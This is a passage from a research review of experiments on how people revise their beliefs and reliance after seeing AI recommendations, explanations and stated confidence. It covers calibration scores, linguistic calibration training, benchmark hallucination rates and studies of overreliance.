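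Participants left their answer unchanged in 78.6% of cases. They rarely changed it when the AI's recommendation agreed with them. When the AI said "More likely Over 21", the average change was indistinguishable from zero among participants whose initial estimate of that probability was above about 62%. Under Bayes' rule, with the AI's actual rates, someone who started at 65% should have gone up to about 84%. When the recommendation contradicted them, people who had been almost certain changed their answers the most.

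Kovach and colleagues compared three rules that might describe this behaviour. One is a flexible version of Bayes' rule that can give too much or too little weight to the prior and the recommendation. Another, the contraction rule, moves a person's belief a fixed fraction of the way towards a typical belief for the recommendation they receive. They estimated this typical belief at 85% for "Over 21" and 14% for "Under 21".

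The third, weighted inertial updating, resembles the maximum-entropy update. It treats "More likely Over 21" as a requirement that the probability be at least 50%. A person who already meets the requirement keeps the same belief. Anyone else moves part of the way to 50%, the closest belief that meets it. The best estimate was 56% of the way, so a person at 10% would move to about 32%. With only two possibilities, relative entropy and any other sensible measure of distance give the same closest belief.

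The table compares some of the averages with unmodified Bayes' rule and the inertial rule. The two middle rows use the midpoint of a ten-point band.

| Belief in "over 21" before | Recommendation | Bayes' rule | Inertial rule | Participants' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 7% | 29% | 32% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | 69% | 48% | 53% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | 23% | 52% | 47% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 91% | 71% | 78% |

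People who were nearly certain changed their beliefs much more than Bayes' rule prescribes, while people near 50% changed theirs only about a third as much as they should have. A general tendency to overreact or underreact could not produce both results. The inertial rule, with one adjustable number, accounted for 91% of the predictable variation in the average responses. The contraction rule did about as well with four adjustable numbers, and the flexible Bayesian rule accounted for 42% with three.

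When Kovach and colleagues let each person interpret "more likely" in their own way, for instance as at least 60%, the inertial rule fitted 62% of participants better and the flexible Bayesian rule fitted the other 38% better. A system therefore could not safely use one rule to predict how all its users would respond.

The Bayesian figures assume that, given a person's true age, the AI's recommendation is independent of what the participant saw in the face. If the AI and the participant tend to make the same mistakes, the rational response is different, and almost any change in belief could be rational under some pattern of shared mistakes. But a Bayesian can never raise a probability of exactly 0, and participants often moved a long way from the ends of the scale. Some of those extreme answers may have been hasty, since the median time for a first answer was four seconds. Participants may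 also have looked at the face again when the AI contradicted them, so part of the change may have come from the photograph rather than from any view about the AI.

These revisions improved accuracy only modestly. Participants' estimates were on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of cases before the recommendation and 66.2% after it, while the AI was right in 76.3%. Participants therefore closed about 30% of the gap between their initial accuracy and the AI's.

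### Learning how reliable a system is

People who use a system repeatedly can see how often it is right. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants did ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, with help from what appeared to be a single AI. The AI gave no explanations, and the researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each trial, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

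Beliefs carried over from one task to the next. When a participant's final estimate in one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over seems reasonable, since it was apparently the same AI each time and a system that is good at one thing is often somewhat better than average at others. Biswas and colleagues therefore seem too strict in calling it irrational because the tasks were unrelated. Some people are also more trusting in general, and would give higher estimates in every task without carrying anything over. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation began each task with estimates about 8 points higher. The statistical model that allowed for lasting differences between participants gave the lower figure of 3 points, so carry-over probably accounts for much of the effect but not all.

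To measure learning within a task, Biswas and colleagues used a version of Bayes' rule that treats a belief as an imagined record of past answers. Suppose a user believes the AI is right 60% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen 6 right answers out of 10. One more right answer makes it 7 out of 11, or about 64%. The researchers inferred how firm each belief was by asking participants what they would think if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Participants then changed their beliefs only about half as much as the rule required, so they learned more slowly than their own predictions implied.

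In the grammar task, where 3 of the 10 answers were right, the user in this example should end up expecting the AI to be right 45% of the time (9 out of 20). If they revised their belief only half as much, they would end up at about 52% and still expect the AI to be right more often than not.

The changes behind this average were uneven. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change at all. Among those that did, the average response was about 95% of what Bayes' rule required. The paper uses the term "belief update gate" for this separation between whether an estimate changes and how far it changes. An estimate was more likely to change when the AI's result was more surprising.

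These results don't show that people are nearly perfect Bayesians whenever they pay attention, as Biswas and colleagues themselves warn. Someone might let several small changes build up and then report them all at once, which would make the reports that moved look more responsive than the person was. Biswas and colleagues add that an unchanged number does not prove an unchanged belief. In the example above, a right answer calls for a change of less than 4 points, and many people wouldn't bother to move a slider that far. But the participants whose estimates never moved in 30 trials did have something to learn. The feedback they saw was as surprising as everyone else's, and they finished each task about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy on average, compared with 21 for the rest.

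### A more realistic receiver

Participants in the image classifier experiments saw explanations but were asked only which label the AI had given. The 2026 experiments had participants give probabilities, but showed them recommendations or answers without reasons. Neither set of experiments tested the full situation in the formal model, where an explanation changes what someone believes about the world. The results still suggest how to make the model's receiver more like a person.

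The idea that people make the smallest sufficient change to their beliefs is fairly well supported. Someone who is 65% sure that a person is over 21 already agrees with "more likely over 21", so the message requires no change, even though a Bayesian would learn something from it. A system can avoid losing this information by giving a number. If it said "85%", a user who followed the inertial rule and went 56% of the way would move from 65% to about 76%. It is less certain that people would do this, but Kovach and colleagues found suggestive evidence in data from radiologists who had received an AI's probabilities. The radiologists, too, changed their beliefs most when the advice contradicted a belief they had been nearly certain of.

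Users also need beliefs about the system, and they predictably start by projecting their own perspective onto it. A user who assumes that the AI has noticed what they noticed will misjudge it mainly where its information differs from theirs, so an explanation should concentrate on those differences. To identify them, the system needs information about what the user would have concluded unaided.

Complete trust is the least realistic assumption. In the age experiment, participants gave the AI's recommendations more weight when they thought it was more accurate, and less when they were more confident in their own first answers. If beliefs about accuracy also carry over between tasks, a chatbot that corrected one patient's grammar well and another's badly could leave them with different beliefs about a dose the next day, even if they had the same prior and read the same honest message.

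## Do explanations show users how sure the system is?

The AI assistant in the age experiment gave only a verdict, and participants had to guess its confidence. Adding reasons doesn't necessarily help. "The answer is C, because ..." can read the same whether the system gave C a probability of 95% or 46%. In the entropic model, whether the answer is right is a topic that the explanation leaves out. The expected value of that topic is the system's confidence, and readers who aren't told it have to infer it from other clues, such as the tone or length of the text.

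### Two scores for confidence

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions, six of them correctly, and a reader estimates how likely each answer is to be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far such estimates are from the actual success rate. To compute it, sort the answers into groups by the reader's confidence, find the difference in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the differences, weighted by group size:

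ECE = Σ (n/N) × |confidence − accuracy|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose the reader is 90% confident in five answers, of which four are right, and 60% confident in the other five, of which two are right. The ECE is then 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15. A perfect score is 0. Because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, it treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike.

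The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. (The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, as the cut-off moves.) This reader's six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer received more confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer received more in 2, and the two tied in 10. Ties usually count as half, so the AUC is 17/24, or 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

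| Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in four, 60% in two | 90% in one, 60% in three | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 60% in all | 60% in all | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20% in all | 10% in all | 0.52 | 1 |

The reader in the second row is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know which answers to check. The reader in the third row can always tell right answers from wrong ones but would still distrust all ten.

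Both scores compare confidence with whether the answers are right, so they can also be computed for the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the reader's and the model's ECE the calibration gap, and the difference between their AUCs the discrimination gap. Either gap can be zero even when the reader and the model differ in confidence. For example, if half the answers are right, and the model is 60% sure of each one while the reader is 40% sure, both have an ECE of 0.1 even though their confidence differs by 20 points on every answer.

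### What readers infer from the text

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States and gave each 40 questions. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated the probability that its answer was right. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to check the answers, so they had to rely mainly on the explanations.

In the first set of experiments, 122 participants read explanations that the models wrote without being told how sure to sound. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions. The "matched wording" columns come from a second set of experiments.

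| Model | ECE: model | ECE: readers, default text | ECE: readers, matched wording | AUC: model | AUC: readers, default text | AUC: readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' own confidence was higher for the right one about three times in four. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one only about three times in five, which is not much better than chance. The models' confidence therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the readers. With GPT-3.5, the readers' rate (the AUC) was 0.600 for participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic and 0.579 for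 the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The calibration gap is less consistent. It was large for the exam questions, where readers were mostly overconfident, and small for trivia. The choice of questions probably accounts for some of the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues included many questions that were hard for the models, to cover the whole range of model confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 that participants saw. Someone who knew from everyday use how often such a model is right would therefore have looked overconfident. But the selection can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM2's readers had the highest calibration error of all, even though its accuracy was about the same on the full set of exam questions (51%) as on the selection (50%).

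Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the explanations sounded surer than the models were. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that a model that has given an answer may then write whatever text makes that answer likely. The experiment can't separate these conjectures, and its procedure suggests a simpler reason. After the model had answered, the researchers sent it a second prompt that contained the answer and asked for an explanation. This was a request for reasons in favour of the answer, so doubts would have been slightly off topic. A chatbot that reasons and answers in one response might express more doubt than these models did.

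### Length and wording

The other 179 participants read explanations for which the researchers had told each model to say that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give its reasons at length, briefly, or not at all. The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, the brief ones 24 to 34, and those without reasons 9. Every question appeared about equally often in each of the nine versions.

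Readers were most confident after long explanations, less confident after brief ones, and least confident after bare statements. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the data moderately favour no difference. Both figures are lower than those for the default explanations, perhaps because the expressions of confidence were unrelated to whether the answer was right, so following them added noise.

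By Bayes' rule, length should raise a reader's confidence only if the model writes more when it is right. Here the researchers had set the length, so it was not evidence that an answer was right. Participants could not have known that, and people who can explain something in detail often do know more about it. Steyvers and colleagues attribute the effect of length to shallow reading. Participants may also have been following a habit that works fairly well with people but fails with a program that can write a hundred fluent words about anything.

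The wording strongly affected people's confidence. For all three models, confidence was lowest after "not sure", higher after "somewhat sure" and highest after "sure". So people do notice doubt when the text expresses it.

However, the instructions changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. One question described a moving cart that hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and asked what the two carts then have in common. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A brief version expressed doubt about the right answer and then gave a different letter as correct. The model had produced reasons to fit the requested level of doubt, so a reader who believed them would have learned something false about carts, even if the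 level of doubt was appropriate.

### Matching the words to the confidence

Since readers respond to wording, a system could choose its wording according to its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested a rule for doing this. For GPT-3.5, the explanation should use "not sure" if the model's confidence is at most 0.65, "somewhat sure" if it is between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" if it is above 0.75.

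The researchers tested this rule on responses they had already collected, so nobody used a system that followed it. They kept only the responses in which the participant happened to have seen the wording the rule would have chosen. Among these, both gaps were narrower for all three models (see the table above). With GPT-3.5, the readers' ECE fell from 0.264 to 0.150 and their AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.694, which closed about two thirds of the discrimination gap.

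Steyvers and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best scores on these same responses, so the figures somewhat overstate the improvement. But averaged over every pair of thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649, still better than with the default explanations. A further experiment with 81 participants, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results. The simulation may understate the benefit of matching wording to confidence, because these participants saw confident and hesitant phrases that were unrelated to accuracy. People who used a system whose phrases tracked its confidence might learn to pay more attention to them.

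For trivia, matched wording lowered readers' expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.111, below the model's own 0.141. GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident on these questions, and the researchers had fitted the thresholds using the correct answers, so the rule corrected the model's confidence as well as conveying it. If the goal is for readers to share the system's beliefs, part of this improvement counts as an error.

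Better judgement of the answers did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer of their own after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they departed from it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. That is well below the model's usual accuracy of around 50%, so participants did tend to abandon it where it was weak, but they had nothing better to put in its place. Matched wording left their accuracy unchanged. Outside an experiment, someone who knows that an answer is doubtful can look it up or ask somebody else. (Whether people accept and reject the right answers is a separate question with a literature of its own.)

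All three models are old, so their accuracy and calibration are a poor guide to current systems. The effects of length and wording are more likely to still hold because they depend on how people read, although people have had a few more years to get used to machines that write fluently.

### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

A phrase such as "somewhat sure" suits a single answer, but a paragraph may contain a dozen claims, some of which the system is sure of and others it has almost guessed. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, proposed judging such a text by the predictions its readers make. Suppose a doctor reads a model's note about a patient and then forecasts which condition the patient has, giving 20% to one and 80% to another. By their definition, the model is linguistically calibrated for this doctor if such forecasts are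 calibrated, so that conditions given 80% turn out to be present 80% of the time.

The definition depends on what is true, not on what the model believes. It also depends on the reader. In one test, Band and colleagues took "likely" to mean 75% and "possible" to mean 30%, based on an earlier study of how people interpret these words. The same text would be miscalibrated for a reader who takes "possible" to mean 50%.

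They trained a small open model, Llama 2 7B, in two steps. The first taught it to express confidence. They had the model write eight paragraphs on each topic, then asked a stronger model, Claude 2, to merge them into one and give each claim a level of confidence based on how many of the eight contained it. For instance, if nine in ten paragraphs named the band Alt-J and one in twenty named Blur, the summary would give these as roughly 90% and 5%. They then trained Llama 2 to write such summaries directly. This step treats the frequency of an answer as a degree of belief, an assumption Keeling and Street question, but the second step can correct for it.

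In that second step, the model wrote a paragraph, a simulated reader used it to answer a related trivia question, and the model received a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer:

reward = ln f(y)

where f is the reader's forecast and y the correct answer. This is the logarithmic score that Leike and Enßlin derive, with the sign reversed, and it discourages bluffing. Imagine questions with two plausible answers, where the model's favourite is right three times in four. If the text leads the reader to forecast 75% and 25%, the average reward is 0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25, or −0.56. If it leads the reader to be certain of the favourite, the reward is 0 when the favourite is right, but when it is wrong the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Band and colleagues treated any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which makes the reward −9.2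 in that case and the average −2.3.

The simulated reader consisted of two other language models, one that listed the answers proposed in a paragraph and one that gave each answer a probability. One penalty kept the probabilities summing to roughly 1, and another discouraged the model that wrote the paragraphs from producing odd texts that would score well with the simulated reader but mislead real readers.

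One question was what Hiram Percy Maxim, who invented the car muffler, had invented for guns. The correct answer is the silencer. A version of Llama 2 trained only to be factually correct wrote, without hedging, that he had invented the Maxim machine gun. The linguistically calibrated version gave probabilities of 50% for the Maxim gun, 25% for the silencer and 25% for "the machine gun". Two of these answers overlap, since the Maxim gun is a machine gun, but a reader who adopted the probabilities would give the correct answer a 25% chance rather than none.

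The table compares these two versions across several kinds of question. The model's second step of training used only trivia.

| Test | Accuracy: trained for correctness | ECE: trained for correctness | Accuracy: linguistically calibrated | ECE: linguistically calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated readers | 63% | 0.367 | 65% | 0.108 |
| Trivia, human readers | 60% | 0.404 | 60% | 0.116 |
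| Science exams, simulated readers | 56% | 0.439 | 57% | 0.213 |
| Biomedicine, simulated readers | 38% | 0.620 | 39% | 0.342 |
| Claims in short biographies, simulated readers | 40% | 0.601 | 47% | 0.266 |

The comparison is less even than it looks. In the simulated tests, Band and colleagues assumed that readers would be 100% confident in a text that stated no confidence, so the ECE of the version trained for correctness is 1 minus its accuracy. The human readers behaved in almost exactly the same way, but they were unusual. Band and colleagues had told them to take the text literally and ignore what they knew. They selected 15 people from 117 through two rounds of tests, and later dropped five whose judgements agreed too little with Claude's. Steyvers and colleagues gave their participants no such instructions, and the default explanations seldom left them so badly calibrated.

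A text that gave every claim the same middling confidence would also score well against that baseline. To rule this out, Band and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence. They found that the model used a wide range of confidence levels and that, on trivia, its accuracy rose with its confidence. Comparing the two training steps is a fairer way to measure what the reward added. With simulated readers on trivia, the ECE was 0.166 after the first step and 0.108 after the second.

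Calibration got worse as the questions moved away from trivia. In biomedicine, where the model was right only 39% of the time, confidence and accuracy still differed by 34 points on average. Band and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy for biographies to the calibrated model making more claims that were vague but true. A score that counts each true claim equally can't be used to distinguish careful writing from evasive writing.

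More capable models were not necessarily better at this. GPT-4, without special training, answered 78% of the trivia questions correctly but had an ECE of 0.220, twice that of the much weaker Llama 2. Asking it to include probabilities lowered the ECE only to 0.212. Showing it eight examples of summaries with confidence levels lowered it to 0.119, so GPT-4 already had an ability that simply asking for probabilities had not brought out.

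### How often current models guess

The bluntest way for a system to convey that it doesn't know something is to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they do so. The test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

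rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all cases where the model did not answer correctly.

How often a user gets a guess instead of an admission of ignorance depends a great deal on the model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate of guessing in November at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the maximum setting for effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the best overall score on the test in late October according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), guesses far less. Artificial Analysis gives its rate as 4% at medium effort, the lowest of any model, and reports the same rate for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

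The trend over time is harder to read. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra looks like a partial reversal, but it is not strictly comparable because the firm changed the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy. The change may not matter much, since questions that nearly every model gets right hardly affect this rate.

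A model can have a high rate and still give few wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers per hundred questions, so the model must give wrong answers to about 12% of questions. Dividing that by the 21% it fails to get right implies a rate of about 57%. A model that knew the answers to only 20% of the questions and guessed wrongly on a fifth of the others would have a rate of just 20%, but it would give 16 wrong answers per hundred questions. Even a model that knows very little can keep its rate low by declining to answer nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%.

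A high rate also doesn't prove that a model can't gauge its own uncertainty. Under the net score, an answer with a probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model follows this policy and its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. It would decline half of them and answer 12.5% wrongly, for a rate of 20%. If its confidence were spread evenly from 50 to 100%, it would answer everything and get a quarter wrong, for a rate of 100%. The word "guess" can refer to an answer with little basis or to a reasonable answer that happened to be wrong.

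Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for other measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and, a few hours later, as 2%. Artificial Analysis put it at 51%. These figures are too far apart to be measuring the same thing. A rate that counted errors among all answers would be much lower than one that leaves out every right answer.

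The test grades each response as right, wrong, partly right or declined, but these categories do not capture how sure the wording sounded. Excluding partly right answers, about 87% of the answers Fable 5.2 gives are right. A reader who knew this could start with 87% confidence in its answer to a similar question, but would need the text to show whether that answer was more likely than usual to be right. Measuring whether the text shows readers this would require an experiment with readers.

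## Do explanations lead users to accept right answers and reject wrong ones?

A user who can't tell how sure a system is still has to decide whether to use its answer. They may accept a wrong answer, which is called overreliance, or reject a right one and lose the system's help. A good explanation could reduce both mistakes by supporting right answers and exposing the flaws in wrong ones. A merely persuasive explanation would make users accept more answers, whether right or wrong.

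### Two acceptance rates

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people in the US to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about animal conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 70% of the details were right, and the rest were plausible errors that the researchers had told the AI to write. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation by a language model.

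The groups judged 81 to 86% of the answers correctly, and the differences were not statistically significant. But they accepted very different numbers of answers. If p is the share of right answers, a the acceptance rate for right answers and b the acceptance rate for wrong ones, then

acceptance = p × a + (1 − p) × b

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Irons and colleagues report overall acceptance and accuracy, so we can use these equations to calculate the approximate values of a and b in the last two columns.

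| Participants saw | Accepted overall | Judged correctly | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Matching paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

People who saw explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people who had the article. Accuracy hardly reflects this, because they also accepted more right answers, and right answers were more common:

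change in accuracy = p × (increase in a) − (1 − p) × (increase in b)

Here the change in accuracy is 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 33, or about −5 points. If the acceptance rates stayed the same and the AI were right about 82% of the time, accuracy would not change.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses another measure, *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was about 21% with explanations and 11% with the full article. A user who accepts every answer has a false trust equal to the system's error rate, so the figures can be compared only between systems that err equally often.

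People reached correct judgements faster with an explanation (25 seconds on average) than with the article (46 seconds). But the instructions may have encouraged them to trust the explanations too much. The researchers told people that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but had actually prompted that AI to justify the answer. The AI still objected to some of the wrong answers.

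### More agreement, little more accuracy

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effects of explanations and links to web pages separately. Each of their 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta, which was right on four of them. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation by GPT-4o, some with links, some with both and some with neither. The last column averages participants' accuracy on the questions Theta got right and their accuracy on those it got wrong.

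| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or links, people agreed with wrong answers more than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, and accuracy rose by only 3 points. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the links undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

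Links helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Careful people may have clicked more often, so the links might not account for the whole difference.

A contradiction in an explanation can also show users that an answer is wrong, but people usually agreed with such answers anyway. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. With only three such questions, some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

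More persuasive explanations do not seem to increase agreement further. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction. Three quarters of them also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each case they learned whether they had been right.

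Marusich and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as explanations became more persuasive, but it didn't differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction. This increase was smaller and less certain with persuasive explanations, and it tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, which also slowed people down. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. About 30% of participants outperformed the AI when they saw only its prediction or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% when the explanation was persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance.

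*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with language models in place of human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of how a program had forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and the same two models judged whether each forecast was reliable. For some forecasts, the researchers had given the program false records of past use that made no sense for the season. The judges identified 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw only the data, and 15% when they also read an explanation. With ordinary data, they correctly accepted 95.0% of forecasts without an explanation and 98.3% with one.

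The explanations correctly described how the program had used the false records. A faithful explanation can therefore make a bad forecast seem sensible, at least to these judges. In another test, the judges estimated the size of the program's error. An explanation written for a different week raised their confidence about as much as one for the right week, and neither significantly improved their accuracy. Whether people would react the same way is unknown.

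### Arguments for and against

One way to counter one-sided persuasion is to also give readers the case against an answer. Palod and colleagues tested this with 125 high-school graduates, using problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They chose people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

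Each of the five groups of 25 saw different material alongside the answers. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before it answers, and many companies show users only a summary of it. DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments after the answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
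| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that two-sided arguments alone help people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Traces also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, since they raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Summaries, like two-sided arguments, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers.

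Users shown two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, 7 points less than the group given no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and the main results include no significance tests. Two-sided arguments are promising, but little evidence supports them so far.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped them judge answers correctly. They rated one-sided arguments as helpful in 83% of cases, more often than any other kind, and traces in 56.5%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

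### Where explanations helped

The most favourable result comes from questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave ten such questions to 80 science and engineering students in Israel and paid them for each right answer. Each question had four options, and the researchers chose the set so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six of the ten. All participants saw the model's answer. Some also saw its explanation, an explanation by a human expert, or the model's stated probability for each option.

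| Shown with the answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model scored 60% on its own, so people who read its explanations did better than they would have by always agreeing with it. They were also much more likely to correct its mistakes. Correcting a mistake is harder than rejecting a wrong answer, because they also had to find the right answer among three other options.

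Of the 24-point gain over showing the answer alone, about 16 points came from questions the AI got right and 8 from questions it got wrong. So the explanations helped mainly by making people less reluctant to accept right answers. Each group had only 20 people, but this group's advantage over every other group was large and statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for the correction of errors, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. Whether the result would hold for other questions is less clear, since everyone answered the same small set.

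The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. Among 100 students, accuracy was 24.6% without help and between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Adding written explanations, heatmaps or probabilities made no significant difference. In a smaller experiment, 27 students got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after then seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

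Experts may get more from explanations that point to evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams. On some questions, a team agreed on a guess, saw answers and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The first guesses were right 42.8% of the time and the final answers 81.7%. Someone who relied on the AI systems alone would have reached only 77.6%, even if they always knew which one to believe.

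Teams abandoned wrong guesses 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, the players' guess matched an answer that one AI gave with 95% confidence. They switched to the other AI's answer, given with 80% confidence, because its explanation cited the question's text, and that answer was correct.

Gor and colleagues didn't control which explanations cited clues, so easier questions or better AI systems might account for the difference. A researcher who watched recordings of the games attributed only 4.4% of revised guesses to explanations and 54.8% to agreement between AI answers. The players also tended to look for the wrong things. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best predictors that an AI was right, but quotations and similar wording better predicted which answer the players chose. Only the use of evidence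 was among the best predictors of both.

### What might separate the good results from the bad

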